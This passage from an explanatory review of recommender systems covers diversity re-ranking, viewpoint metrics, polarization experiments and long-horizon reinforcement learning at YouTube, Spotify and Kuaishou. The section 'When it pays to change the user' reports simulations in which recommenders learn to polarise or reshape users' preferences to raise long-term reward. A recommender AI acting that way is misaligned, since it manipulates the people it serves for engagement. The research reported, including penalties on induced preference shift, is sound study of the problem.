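With no limit, every listener gets the hit and total relevance is 2.7. If each song may appear only once, the best assignment gives X to the first listener, Y to the second and the hit to the third, for a total of 2.4. The limit lowers total relevance by 11%, and the loss falls on the listeners who have a good alternative. If the service instead served listeners in order until each song ran out, the first would get the hit, the third would be left with X, and total relevance would fall by 30%.

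A service with hundreds of millions of users can't easily solve this as one problem, but it can get the same result by subtracting a penalty from the scores of heavily exposed items. In the example, a penalty of 0.4 on the hit moves the first two listeners to other songs and leaves the third with the hit, without comparing the listeners. The service could raise the penalty when a song exceeds its limit and lower the penalty when the song falls below it.

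In 2012, Gediminas Adomavicius and YoungOk Kwon tested a simpler rule, which takes the items that a user would probably rate above some threshold and shows the least popular first. The threshold limits how poor a match anyone can get. Zhou, Kuscsik and colleagues (2008), in *Solving the apparent diversity-accuracy dilemma of recommender systems*, combined an algorithm that favours obscure items with a more accurate one. On three datasets, the right mixture was more accurate and more diverse than either standard method they compared it with, and it made different users' lists more distinct. That test used past data, so it can't show how people would have responded to the obscure items.

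Some methods that build all users' lists together still optimize for individual goals. Da Silva and Jannach describe one by Seymen and colleagues that fills one position in every user's list at a time and tracks miscalibration across the whole system. But if all the users like the same genres, their lists can be perfectly calibrated and still contain the same ten films. A designer who wants to spread attention across more films has to include that goal explicitly in the ranking rule.

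Exposure limits control only what people see, so people may still choose the hits. Creators can also defeat diversity rules, for example by releasing the same song under several names.

### What happened when real users got more variety?

Several companies have reported that more diverse lists increased use. Wilhelm and colleagues found that engagement on YouTube's homepage rose substantially in both the short and long term. *CAViaR* (2023) describes a video recommender that estimates how much a lack of variety reduces engagement with each item and adjusts the scores accordingly. In a live test, engagement rose by 1.7% and the number of daily users by 1.5%. *Representation Online Matters* (Silva, Juneja and colleagues, 2023) describes how Pinterest used a DPP to include people with a wider range of skin tones in search results and recommendations. The effect on use ranged from neutral to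 positive, and user satisfaction improved.

The largest loss was in a test on Pass Culture, a French government app that gives 15- to 20-year-olds credit to spend on culture. The government wants them to try things beyond books and cinema. *Diversified recommendations of cultural activities with personalized determinantal point processes* (Ibrahim, Bederina et al., 2025) tested two DPPs on about 400,000 users for ten days. The ordinary system retrieved 1,000 items that suited each user, and the DPP chose up to 60 varied ones. One version considered both predicted relevance and variety, and the other considered only variety.

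| Group | Click rate | Novelty score (maximum 6.5) |
|---|---|---|
| No DPP | 0.54% | 3.13 |
| DPP with relevance | 0.34% | 3.51 |
| DPP without relevance | 0.29% | 3.59 |

The novelty score gives an item points if it is in a category, venue or genre that the user hasn't tried. With relevance included, novelty rose by 12% and clicks fell by 37%. Ibrahim and colleagues call the DPP promising, but the score measures what the app recommended, while the government's goal is for young people to go to the theatre. If users were equally likely to click on familiar and unfamiliar suggestions, the total novelty of what they clicked on fell by about 29%. They may have been more likely to click on the unfamiliar ones, and a few extra museum visits might be worth many lost clicks on manga, but the figures don't establish either.

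The results probably differ from YouTube's partly because the two systems defined variety differently. YouTube's team learned its definition from users' behaviour, so the system added variety where users seemed to want it. Pass Culture measured variety by comparing the text of titles and descriptions, and used it to pursue a public goal that users may not share. Its DPP also gave relevance too little weight, which Ibrahim and colleagues plan to increase. The successful examples may be unrepresentative, since companies have more reason to publish a test that led to a launch than one that failed.

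Spotify recently tested a way to choose the target mix of music and podcasts for each situation. Feijer, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2025, *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits*) observed that people's appetite for podcasts varies with the time of day, the day of the week and the device. Calibrating to the last 90 days of listening ignores this and gives someone the same mix on Monday morning as on Saturday night. They trained a neural network to choose the mix most likely to get the user to play something in that situation, and had the system try other mixes 1.5% of the time to keep learning.

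Compared with the 90-day method, the new one raised total minutes streamed by 1.28% and made people 36.6% more likely to play a podcast when they saw one. Spotify adopted it in March 2025. Both groups had calibrated lists, so the test doesn't show the effect of calibration itself. The system also learns from whether someone plays something in that session, so it is a myopic recommender with a more varied page. Apart from the work at Pinterest, these tests measured use, not whether people were better off.

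### Topics and viewpoints

Ten news articles on ten subjects are diverse by most of the measures above even if they all share one party's perspective, while ten articles by different parties about the same tax bill look repetitive. Re-ranking by topic can even reduce the variety of viewpoints. Articles for and against the bill share most of their vocabulary, so a rule that compares texts may treat one as a near copy of the other and remove it. Even when both sides appear, the discussion can narrow to a few aspects of an issue, which *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls "tunnel vision". For example, everyone might argue about the bill's cost without mentioning whom it helps.

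RADio, a set of metrics that Sanne Vrijenhoek and colleagues published in 2022, distinguishes these kinds of variety. Each metric measures the distance between two distributions.

| Metric | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Calibration | The topics and complexity of a user's recommendations with those of her past reading |
| Fragmentation | The news stories recommended to one user with those recommended to another |
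| Activation | How emotional the recommended articles are with how emotional the available articles are |
| Representation | The viewpoints in the recommendations with those in the available articles |
| Alternative Voices | The presence of minority voices in the recommendations with their presence in the available articles |

The metrics give more weight to articles near the top. A list with five articles from the left followed by five from the right is balanced by a simple count. But if each article is weighted by one divided by its rank, the left gets 78% of the weight.

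Vrijenhoek and colleagues don't prescribe one ideal score, because the right score depends on what news is for. An editor who wants to serve each reader's own interests would want recommendations close to past reading and would accept that different people see different stories. One who wants a shared public debate would want low fragmentation and a fair range of viewpoints. The metrics are also limited by the data. The Representation metric compares a list with the available articles, so if a newspaper's own coverage is one-sided, a one-sided list gets a good score. Software can identify an article's topic fairly easily, but identifying whose viewpoint it expresses is harder, since an article that mentions a party may be attacking it.

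### Does seeing the other side help?

Showing people a variety of viewpoints may not reduce polarization, even when that variety is measured well. In a study published in 2018, Christopher Bail and colleagues paid American Twitter users to spend a month following a bot that reposted messages from politicians, commentators and organisations on the other political side. Republicans who followed the liberal bot became more conservative. Democrats who followed the conservative bot became slightly more liberal, but the change wasn't statistically significant. The more recent experiments by Nyhan and colleagues on Facebook and by Liu and colleagues on a copy of YouTube suggest little effect in either direction.

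There are good reasons to doubt that opposing views generally backfire. The bots mostly passed on messages from prominent partisans, who may be among the least persuasive people on the other side. When Andy Guess and Alexander Coppock gave people evidence about gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty in survey experiments, they found no backlash, and opinions tended to move slightly in the direction of the evidence. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid regular Fox News viewers to watch CNN for a month in 2020. The viewers learned about events that Fox had covered less and changed some of their opinions, though the effects largely faded after they returned to their old viewing habits. The Facebook experiment is also weak evidence about opposing views in particular, because it replaced like-minded posts with neutral ones more often than with opposing ones.

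A more diverse ranking could also aim to reduce hostility between parties, even if it doesn't change opinions. In an experiment published in 2021, Ro'ee Levy randomly offered American Facebook users liberal or conservative news outlets to follow. Following outlets from the other side didn't detectably change users' political opinions, but it made them feel slightly less negative about the opposing party. The effect probably also depends on which opposing posts people see. An engagement ranking may pick the ones that start the most arguments, whereas bridging picks posts that people on both sides approve of.

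Levy also found that Facebook's algorithm showed people fewer posts from the opposing outlets they had agreed to follow than from like-minded ones. A user who follows both sides can therefore still get a one-sided feed, unless the ranking rule preserves that variety.

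## How can a recommender be trained for results that arrive months later?

A system can recommend a varied list and still pursue a short-term goal, as Spotify's system for mixing music and podcasts does. To train on later results, designers treat recommendation as a sequence of decisions, where today's list affects whether the user comes back and what she chooses next time.

### Clickbait and the discount factor

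At each step t, the state s_t is what the system has on record about the user and the moment, such as her history and the time of day. The action a_t is the list it shows her. The reward r_t is a number that stands for what the designer wants, such as minutes watched or a return visit. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and the designer looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

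r_0 + δ r_1 + δ² r_2 + …

The discount factor δ, introduced in the first section, is the weight the recommender puts on future rewards. At δ = 0 it considers only immediate rewards, and at δ = 1 it counts a reward next year as much as one today.

Suppose clickbait earns 0.5 per visit and 80% of users return after each visit, while better content earns 0.4 and 90% return. Users make five visits on average with clickbait and ten with better content, so the expected totals are 2.5 and 4.0. With a discount factor δ, the totals become 0.5/(1 − 0.8δ) and 0.4/(1 − 0.9δ).

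| Discount factor | Total from clickbait | Total from better content |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| 0.77 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| 0.9 | 1.79 | 2.11 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 4.00 |

The better content wins only if the discount factor exceeds about 0.77.

To choose a single list, the system needs to estimate the list's Q-value, which is the total reward from showing that list once and then returning to the usual policy. If the usual policy is to show better content, worth 4.0 without discounting, then showing clickbait for one visit has a Q-value of 0.5 + 0.8 × 4.0 = 3.7. That is 0.3 less than showing the better content, even though clickbait earns 0.1 more today. Reinforcement learning methods estimate such values, or improve the policy directly, from records of what happened after each action.

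The discount factor also has to suit the length of a step. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023) point out in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* that two earlier systems used factors of 0.4 and 0.9 with one recommendation per step. If a visit contains ten recommendations, a factor of 0.9 per recommendation amounts to 0.35 per visit, and the recommender again favors clickbait.

### Learning from YouTube's logs

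A recommender learns mostly from logs of what it has already shown and what users did next. It can't make millions of mistakes while learning, as a game-playing program can, because the company would have to show people millions of terrible feeds.

The number of possible actions is also a problem, because there are about 6 × 10^19 ways to choose and order ten videos from a hundred. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019), which describes a live test on YouTube, handles this by estimating a long-term value for each video instead of each list. A list's value is then the sum of its videos' long-term values, each multiplied by the probability that the user picks that video.

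Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, describe a later system that YouTube launched on its Watch page and then extended to its home page and Shorts. It starts from the usual predictions of clicks and watch time, and replaces the hand-designed formula that used to combine them. The model assumes that a viewer reads the list from the top. At each video, she clicks with probability p_clk, leaves the page with probability p_abd, or looks at the next video. The lift of a video is the future reward if she clicks on it minus the future reward if she leaves. Leaving has some value too, because she may return later through a search or the home page. The best order ranks the videos by

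p_clk / (p_clk + p_abd) × lift

An invented example shows why the chance of leaving matters.

| Video | Chance of a click | Chance of leaving | Lift | Click chance × lift | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.60 | 1.5 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.02 | 3 | 0.30 | 2.5 |

The expected lift of the whole list is 0.83 with B first and 0.78 with A first. B drives away just 2% of viewers, so most still see A. A system that only multiplied clicks by lift would put A first.

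In live tests, a simple version that multiplied clicks by lift raised YouTube's main measure of satisfaction by 0.21% compared with the old formula. Adding the chance of leaving raised it by another 0.66%. When Wu and colleagues set the value of leaving to zero, the Watch page's contribution rose by 0.2% but the total across YouTube fell by 0.46%, probably because the page took viewing from other parts of the site.

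"Long-term" has a limited meaning here because the system trains on behaviour from the past few days. It can't directly learn that some type of video makes people stop watching after three months.

### Early signs of a habit

Spotify has worked with a longer period. Maystre and colleagues observed that the podcasts people are most likely to try are often not the ones they keep listening to. They therefore score a podcast that is new to the user as

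P(listens if recommended) × (1 + expected days of further listening)

and count the further listening over about two months. Suppose a comedy show has a 10% chance of a first listen and would bring two more days of listening, while a history series has a 6% chance and would bring nine. The comedy scores 0.3 and the history series 0.6, although a myopic recommender would pick the comedy. To estimate the second part, Spotify looked at people who had discovered each show more than 60 days earlier and counted the days on which they came back to it.

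In one live test, this method raised listening time from recommendations by 81% over 60 days among the affected users. That figure excludes their other listening, which may have been most of the total. A larger test also found an increase in overall podcast listening, so the recommended shows didn't merely displace other podcasts. The method works partly because it assumes that recommending a show affects future listening only to that show, ignoring both the listening it displaces and the annoyance of a bad suggestion. This simplification means it needs far less data than general-purpose reinforcement learning, by a factor of up to 120,000 in offline experiments.

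A podcast released last week has no 60-day record, so *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) predicts the 60-day result from each day's listening as it comes in. If first-week listening has a correlation of 0.7 with the 60-day total, it removes about half of the uncertainty (0.7² = 0.49) more than seven weeks early. The system then draws one plausible value for each show from its current estimates and recommends the show with the highest value. Because the estimate for a new show is uncertain, the value drawn is sometimes high enough for the show to get a trial. These trials also help new creators, which can have long-term value of its own. In a live test, this approach did better than one that didn't use the partial results, and Spotify now uses it in production.

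Early signals can mislead if they mostly identify people who would have returned anyway. Someone who loves a site sees thousands of its pictures, clicks on many and comes back the next day, but the clicks may not be why she comes back. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), a study from Pinterest, looked for behaviour that preceded a lasting rise in activity among people who rarely used the site. Only about 4% of them made that change. Clicks predicted the rise before the analysis adjusted for how many pictures each person had seen, but predicted the opposite afterwards. Saving pictures predicted the rise with or without the adjustment.

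### Training on return visits

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, trains its recommender directly on how soon people come back. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes a system trained to minimise the time between sessions. The system chooses eight weights, one for each predicted response, such as watch time, likes and comments. It then uses the weighted sum of those predictions to pick six videos. X's formula has the same kind of weights, but Kuaishou's system chooses new ones each time a user requests more videos.

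The time between sessions is a poor measure of whether recommendations bring people back, because a big news event can do so whatever the app showed them, and heavy users return quickly anyway. Cai and colleagues therefore divide the actual gap by a predicted one, so that the reward reflects whether someone came back sooner than expected, and they train separate policies for heavy and light users. They also reward immediate responses, because a result that arrives once per session gives little guidance about any single request. They discount future rewards only between sessions, by a factor of 0.95, so that the return visit doesn't lose weight with each request before it.

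In a live comparison with an automated search for good weights, the new system increased app openings by 0.45% and daily users by 0.2% after 100 days. Next-day retention, the share of users who return the day after a visit, rose by 0.053%. For an app with 100 million daily users, even a 0.2% increase means 200,000 more people each day.

Cai and colleagues first tested the system on simulated users, where next-day retention was 61.8%, compared with 58.7% for the same kind of baseline. This relative gain of 5.3% was a hundred times the gain with real people.

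A shorter gap between visits is also an ambiguous goal, because it may mean that people enjoy the app more or that they have picked up a habit of checking it.

### Ratings, surveys and the evidence from industry

Quality ratings and surveys are available much sooner than retention data. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, collected the experience of 18 people from seven large platforms and several research institutions. They agreed that ranking by predicted engagement increases retention compared with a chronological feed, and that adding other signals can increase it further. (A journal published a revised version in 2025 as *Ranking by engagement and non-engagement signals*.)

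In two tests of quality signals, results from the first month would have led a company to the wrong choice. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos that it classified as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in the comparison group. Facebook removed several quality terms, including those against clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, these users saw about 0.4% more posts, and most other measures of their activity were higher too. After two years, they were less active than everyone else.

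Surveys ask about a particular post, for example whether it was worth the reader's time. Few people answer, so platforms train a model to predict what everyone else would have said. One platform reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with real answers, so they explained only about 4% of the variation. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that at least one of their survey models was linked to long-term retention, but no clear public evidence supports this.

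A follow-up workshop makes long-horizon methods look less urgent. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 26 experts who took part, including people from 15 platforms, largely agreed that short-term and long-term effects rarely point in opposite directions. At Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the one at two months in 95% of 200 experiments. The short-term version of the measure a company cares about was often hard to beat with anything more elaborate.

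That is good evidence against treating every quick test as misleading. However, Sigerson and colleagues list content quality as one of the few areas where reversals are more common, and content quality is a large part of what a feed controls. Companies also tend to stop tests with very large effects early, so the long tests aren't a fair sample. Two months may be too short, since Facebook's result took up to two years to reverse.

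Even when a short test gets the direction of an effect right, its estimate of the size can be far off. Participants said a ranking change on social media takes about a month to reach half of its eventual effect on the number of daily users. If the effect grows at a steadily declining rate, a one-week test measures about 15% of the eventual effect and a two-week test about 28%.

### Why months are hard to learn from

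A single recommendation is a tiny part of what someone experiences on a service over two months. Maystre and colleagues compare measuring its effect to measuring how one unhealthy meal affects lifetime health. Suppose 80% of listeners still subscribe after 60 days, and one recommendation raises this to 80.01%. An experiment would need about 250 million people in each group to detect the difference reliably. Most of these systems therefore predict something closer to the recommendation, such as further listening to the same show.

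Logs also lack results for actions that nobody took, and a system that picks the action with the highest estimated value tends to pick the one it overestimates most. Suppose a thousand untested videos are each worth 0.4, and the estimates of their value have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest estimate will be about 0.72, so the system will prefer that video to a familiar one worth 0.5. Showing the video would soon reveal the mistake, but a system that only has old logs can't correct it. YouTube's system therefore occasionally moves a random candidate to the top of the list to collect new evidence. Kuaishou's system gives less weight to records in which its current policy differs too much from the one that produced the data.

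A third difficulty is that an early signal can stop predicting the later result once a company optimises it. One participant in the workshop gave the example of day-7 engagement, which might have predicted day-60 engagement in past experiments. A team could then raise day-7 engagement by sending everyone a notification every seven days, but the higher figure would no longer indicate that people liked the service.

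Past experiments can also produce false links between early and later effects. If one group happens to include more heavy users, it will have more clicks in the first week and more visits in the third month. Across many small experiments, clicks will then appear to cause visits even if none of the changes had any effect. Sigerson and colleagues describe splitting each experiment at random and comparing the early effect in one half with the later effect in the other. This removes the false link because the two halves don't share the same chance imbalance.

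### Newer designs, tested on simulated users

Three designs from 2026 address parts of the problem, but the evidence that they improve long-term results comes from simulations or old logs.

*CALMRec* (Zhan, 2026) separates what a user wants now, what she has liked for a long time and what the system has been showing her. It uses a language model to describe items and a separate scoring model to rank them. When the system updates its record of her lasting tastes, it gives less weight to her responses to items it was very likely to show. This corrects the error in the earlier example, where the news app treated its own recommendations as a reader's taste.

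With 1,200 simulated users, CALMRec produced 6.1% to 7.6% more long-term value than the best alternative but lost about 5% in immediate relevance. Some of that advantage comes from the test's design, because the simulator subtracts value for items that rarely appear in the logs and CALMRec penalises those same items. But removing the penalty reduced the value by only about 1%, so the penalty doesn't account for most of the gain. Zhan also reports good results on records from real services, but those records can't show how people would have responded to different lists.

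*LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* (Xia, Peng and Wang, 2026) gives the language model a larger role. In its method, LERL, the language model chooses categories that the user hasn't seen too much of, and a reinforcement learning system then picks items within them. In a simulation based on Kuaishou data, LERL's total reward was 12.3 per session, compared with 9.8 for the next best method. The reward per round was practically the same (0.719 against 0.720), so the whole gain came from longer sessions. The simulated users leave sooner when consecutive lists repeat a category, which favours any method that avoids repetition. Sessions end after at most 20 rounds, so the experiment tests one long visit and can't measure satisfaction over months.

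*Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) is the only one of the three papers that counts some engagement as harmful. One of its two recommender modules earns a point when the user accepts a recommendation. The other earns a point when the user avoids the content and loses one when she stays too long. The simulated users choose partly by habit and partly by planning, much as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model of impulsive and endorsed choices.

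When most content was addictive, a system that only maximised engagement led most simulated users into compulsive use. Adding the second module reduced this, but many users then left the platform. Results were most stable when both modules learned from every interaction, and Livella and colleagues report that this reduced compulsive use without sacrificing engagement. The simulated user has only three actions and no friends on the platform, so the result supports trying the idea on real people but can't predict how well it would work. A real company would also have to decide what length of use counts as too long.

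### Do companies really use this?

Sources disagree on how common it is to train recommenders for long-term results. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes reinforcement learning methods as largely experimental and not yet widely deployed. Yet YouTube, Spotify and Kuaishou have all reported using long-horizon methods in production, and the YouTube and Kuaishou systems use reinforcement learning in the ordinary sense.

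These companies' systems are therefore no longer experimental, but such systems may still not be widely deployed across the industry. Maystre and colleagues, who work on one of the deployed systems, describe short-term training as almost universal. The deployed systems are also limited in scope. Kuaishou's adjusts eight weights, YouTube's adds a small model with roughly 10,000 parameters on top of ordinary predictions, and Spotify's began with podcast suggestions in certain parts of the app. None of the three reports describes a system that plans a user's whole experience over months.

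### When it pays to change the user

A system that counts later rewards can also increase them by changing what the user wants. Suppose serving a user's current taste yields a reward of 0.4 per session. Five sessions of less suitable content, at 0.3 each, would shift her to a taste that yields 0.6. Those five sessions lose 0.5 in total, and each later session gains 0.2, so the system recovers the loss after 7.5 sessions, counting the first five. A myopic system, which maximizes only the immediate reward, would keep serving her current taste.

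If she always returns, the investment increases the total discounted reward when the discount factor is above about 0.80. In the clickbait example, the better content produced a higher total only above 0.77. The numbers are invented and their closeness is a coincidence, but both results depend on the discount factor. A designer who raises it so that the system stops driving people away also increases the reward for changing the people who stay.

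The change could be good for her, as when someone learns to love jazz after hearing five unfamiliar albums. Music teachers encourage this kind of change on purpose. But the reward would be the same if she had only become more predictable, for example by getting so angry about politics that she clicks on anything that confirms her views. The system can learn to cause either change from data in which certain lists tend to precede higher rewards, without any concept of taste or manipulation.

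Training each model only on immediate reward may not be enough to prevent this. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike (2020) gave learning systems an option that increased their reward at the current step but reduced it at the next. Systems trained only on the current step should always take that option. But when an outer process ran several of them side by side and repeatedly copied the most successful, they often learned to give up immediate reward for better conditions later. In a simulated news recommender, the same kind of selection led to larger changes in the users.

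Companies also select among models, and Sigerson and colleagues report that large platforms run 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year. If a company keeps whichever version retains the most users, it may favour versions that change people in profitable ways, even if no model is trained on anything beyond the next click. Krueger and colleagues didn't test this on a real platform. Their remedy was to keep moving the learning systems between groups of users, so that no system is rewarded for changes it caused. For a recommender, this would also remove the reward for making users happy enough to return, which is the reason for long-horizon training.

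In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Charles Evans (2023) call it "user tampering" when a system changes people's opinions as part of a policy that maximises long-term engagement. In their simulation of political content, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm consistently learned to polarise users with its early recommendations, because polarised users responded more reliably to matching posts. They argue that existing safeguards don't solve the problem, because the system changes users through ordinary recommendations, which it must be free to make.

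Micah Carroll, Anca Dragan, Stuart Russell and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2022) proposed a way to limit such changes in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They train a model on past interactions to predict how people's preferences would develop under a recommender that the company hasn't launched yet. The designer can then reject that recommender, or train it with a penalty for moving preferences too far from a baseline. In simplified form, the objective becomes

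Σ_t δ^t [ r_t − k × d(u_t, b_t) ]

where u_t is the user's estimated preferences, b_t is the baseline, d is the distance between them and k sets the size of the penalty. In the example above, a penalty of 0.2 or more per session for as long as the user's taste stays shifted would make the investment unprofitable at any discount factor.

In simulations by Carroll and colleagues, recommenders with such a penalty avoided manipulative behaviour and still generated engagement. The estimate would be much less certain with real people, because their preferences can only be inferred from their choices, which also depend on what the recommender shows them.

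### Has it happened on a real platform?

All three papers used simulated users, so they show that the incentive exists and that a learning algorithm can follow it, but not that a deployed system has done so. Evidence from real platforms is indirect. *Recency Dropout for Recurrent Recommender Systems* (2022) describes a four-week test on a service with billions of users, in which a reinforcement learning recommender learned to rely less on each person's latest actions. The benefit kept growing during the test, which the paper attributes to users changing in response to the recommendations. That may be right, but users could simply have learned that the recommendations were worth looking at, rather than been made easier to satisfy. The experiment on X also found a lasting change in the accounts people followed, but it didn't show that the algorithm had any long-term objective.

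A company could test for preference shift more directly by giving the long-horizon group and the control group the same recommender after several months and checking whether their choices still differed. If they did, the earlier recommendations had changed the users or the accounts they followed. To find out whether the system had made some sessions worse in order to produce that change, the company could look for lists that scored badly at the time but raised the value of later sessions, as in the example of the five poor sessions. None of the company reports discussed here describes such a test.

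### Compared with what?

Measuring a preference shift requires a baseline, and different baselines give different answers. Suppose jazz rises from 20% of a listener's choices in January to 45% in June. Among similar people whom the service randomly assigned to a simpler recommender, it rises from 20% to 30%. The listener's shift is 25 percentage points measured against January, but 15 measured against the comparison group in June.

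Her tastes have shifted by 25 percentage points since January. Her January tastes are an easy baseline to measure, but a penalty for moving away from them applies to every change, including what she learned from friends or at a concert. If the penalty were large, the system would favor recommendations that keep her tastes as they were.

Compared with the other group, the shift is 15 points. Carroll and colleagues suggest this kind of baseline, based on how preferences would have developed without interference from the system. It allows for ordinary change, and a company can estimate it with a randomised experiment. But the size of the shift depends on which list the company chooses as the alternative, because no list is neutral. A popularity chart would push her toward hits, and a chronological feed would push her toward whoever posts most often.

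Asking her in June whether she approves of the change may not avoid that choice, because the recommendations may have shaped her answer. What she said in January about her preferences is more useful. If she said then that she wanted to explore jazz, the extra 15 points are what she asked for, but if she said she wanted less of it, they are a warning sign, even if she now plays it every day.

A comparison group is the most defensible baseline for measuring how much a recommender changes people, as long as the company states which alternative it used. But the comparison can't establish whether the change was acceptable. Users' earlier statements about what they wanted are better evidence of that than their later clicks, although a rule that held users to those statements would not allow for sincere changes of mind.

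## How can effects on the whole group be written into the ranking rule?

A system that plans months ahead may still account only for effects on the person it serves. To include effects on everyone else, a designer needs a formula for the collective outcome (C(t) in the expression from the first section) and a way to estimate how each recommendation changes it. Most attempts concern politics. Some researchers model how opinions spread from person to person and choose recommendations that steer the result. Bridging rewards posts that people on opposing sides both approve of, without predicting opinions. Recently, researchers have also used language models to read each post and score how well it serves a social goal.

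### A model of how opinions spread

In Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen's 1990 model, an opinion is a number, for example from −1 (strongly against a policy) to 1 (strongly for it). At each step, a person's opinion becomes a weighted average of her current opinion, the opinions of people who influence her, and the opinion she started with. Because the starting opinion keeps its weight, people can influence each other forever without agreeing.

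Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues (2026), in *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization*, added a recommender and creators to this model. If user i sees content from creator j, her next opinion is

u_i(t+1) = (1 − s_i) × [ Σ_k a_ik u_k(t) + b_i c_j(t) ] + s_i u_i(0)

Here s_i is her stubbornness, a_ik is the weight she gives to person k (including herself), c_j is the creator's opinion and b_i is the weight she gives to recommended content. The weights inside the brackets add up to 1.

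Suppose a user starts with an opinion of 0.2 and has a stubbornness of 0.2. She gives a weight of 0.5 to her own current opinion, 0.3 to friends whose opinions average −0.4, and 0.2 to a creator whose opinion is 0.8. Her next opinion is 0.8 × (0.10 − 0.12 + 0.16) + 0.04, or about 0.15. If the friends' and creator's opinions stayed fixed, she would settle at 0.12. If she had no friends and their weight went to the creator, she would settle at 0.60.

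Each creator also moves toward the average opinion of their current audience but keeps some attachment to earlier views. The recommender chooses that audience, so it influences creators too.

Schüepp and colleagues define satisfaction as the average distance between a user's opinion and the content she consumed, with a minus sign in front, so it is highest when the content matches her opinion exactly. To measure clustering, they sort users into groups with similar opinions and calculate a silhouette coefficient for each user:

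(b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is her average distance from the others in her group and b is her average distance from the nearest other group. A user who is 0.1 from her own group and 0.5 from the next one scores 0.8. Scores near zero mean that the groups run into each other.

A recommender that maximises satisfaction shows each user the creator whose opinion is closest to her own. Schüepp and colleagues prove that if users have no social ties and creators never change their views, each user always stays with the same creator and her opinion moves steadily closer to that creator's. Users then cluster around creators.

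### Recommending from the user's social circle

To counter this, Schüepp and colleagues propose a recommender called RS(d). It averages the user's opinion with those of the people who influence her, directly or through others, up to d steps away. It then picks the creators closest to that average. At d = 0 it uses only her own opinion. At d = 1 it adds the opinions of the people who influence her directly, and at d = 2 it also adds those of the people who influence them.

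For example, take a user at 0.6 whose two friends are at 0.3 and 0. Each friend has one other friend, one at −0.4 and the other at −0.5. RS(0) searches for creators near 0.6, RS(1) for creators near 0.3 and RS(2) for creators near 0. Moving from RS(0) to RS(2) therefore gives the user content that is closer to the views of her wider circle and further from her own.

The main simulation had 600 users, 50 creators and two topics. Opinions were initially spread at random. Each user had about 11 connections, and users with similar opinions were more likely to be connected. At each step, the recommender offered each user five creators and the user picked one, usually a close match.

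At d = 0, users formed distinct clusters around creators, and the clusters became sharper over time. At d = 6, clustering fell, but satisfaction also fell substantially. Schüepp and colleagues found the best compromise at d = 3, where clustering dropped sharply while satisfaction stayed high. The pattern was similar after 50 and 500 steps. They also compared d = 0 with d = 3 on a real network of 4,039 Facebook users, with 120 creators and three topics. Only the friendships in that test were real. The researchers generated the opinions, giving similar ones to people in the same part of the network.

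The best value of d depends on the network, so a platform couldn't simply adopt 3. Each extra step reaches people whose views are somewhat further from the user's. At a high enough d, the average covers nearly everyone and hardly differs from one user to the next, so the recommender keeps picking the same few creators with views near the average. That would reduce clustering by giving people less variety, and creators with unusual views would lose their audience. RS(d) can also do little where groups are most divided. If no links connect two groups, neither group's average includes the other, however large d is.

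### How much depends on the opinion model?

Some of the results follow directly from the assumptions. In their main theorem, Schüepp and colleagues prove that if each user stays with one creator, opinions settle, and that increasing the influence of either the social network or recommended content decreases the influence of the other. The second part is true because the weights add up to 1, and it would hold for any two quantities with a fixed total. The theorem also counts the weight a user gives her own opinion as part of the social network's influence, so her friends could gain influence at the expense of her own judgment without changing the recommender's share.

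Similarly, if satisfaction means agreement, content that agrees less with the user must satisfy her less at that moment. But people often enjoy posts that tell them something new, and as De Pasquale and colleagues acknowledge, they may also engage with content they find offensive or enraging. A real engagement ranker, such as the one Milli and colleagues studied on Twitter, may therefore be quite different from RS(0).

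The model's most important assumption is that people always move toward what they see. Ignoring the rest of the model, a user at 0.6 who gives a weight of 0.1 to content at 0 moves to 0.54. If she reacts against the content by the same amount, she moves to 0.66, so a recommender that shows her moderate content makes her more extreme. In the experiment by Bail and colleagues, Republicans who followed a liberal bot moved away from the views they were shown. Most of the later experiments found little movement either way. If that is right, the choice of d would hardly affect opinions.

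The simulation instead assumes that recommendations have a strong influence. Recommended content gets a weight between 0.2 and 0.8, and each friend gets between 0.025 and 0.05, so one recommended creator typically counts for as much as 13 friends, which is more than the average simulated user has. Seven weeks with X's algorithm changed political opinions by only about a tenth of a standard deviation. The two can't be compared directly because a step in the simulation doesn't correspond to any number of days, but the experiments give no evidence that feeds outweigh all of a person's friends.

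The silhouette coefficient measures clustering as a ratio, so it stays the same if all the distances shrink in proportion. Two tight groups at −0.1 and 0.1 can score as high as two looser groups at −1 and 1, although the first population nearly agrees. Wang and colleagues report that studies of echo chambers reach different conclusions largely because they define and measure them differently. A low silhouette score is likewise only one of several things a designer might want, and it doesn't measure how warmly people feel toward the other side.

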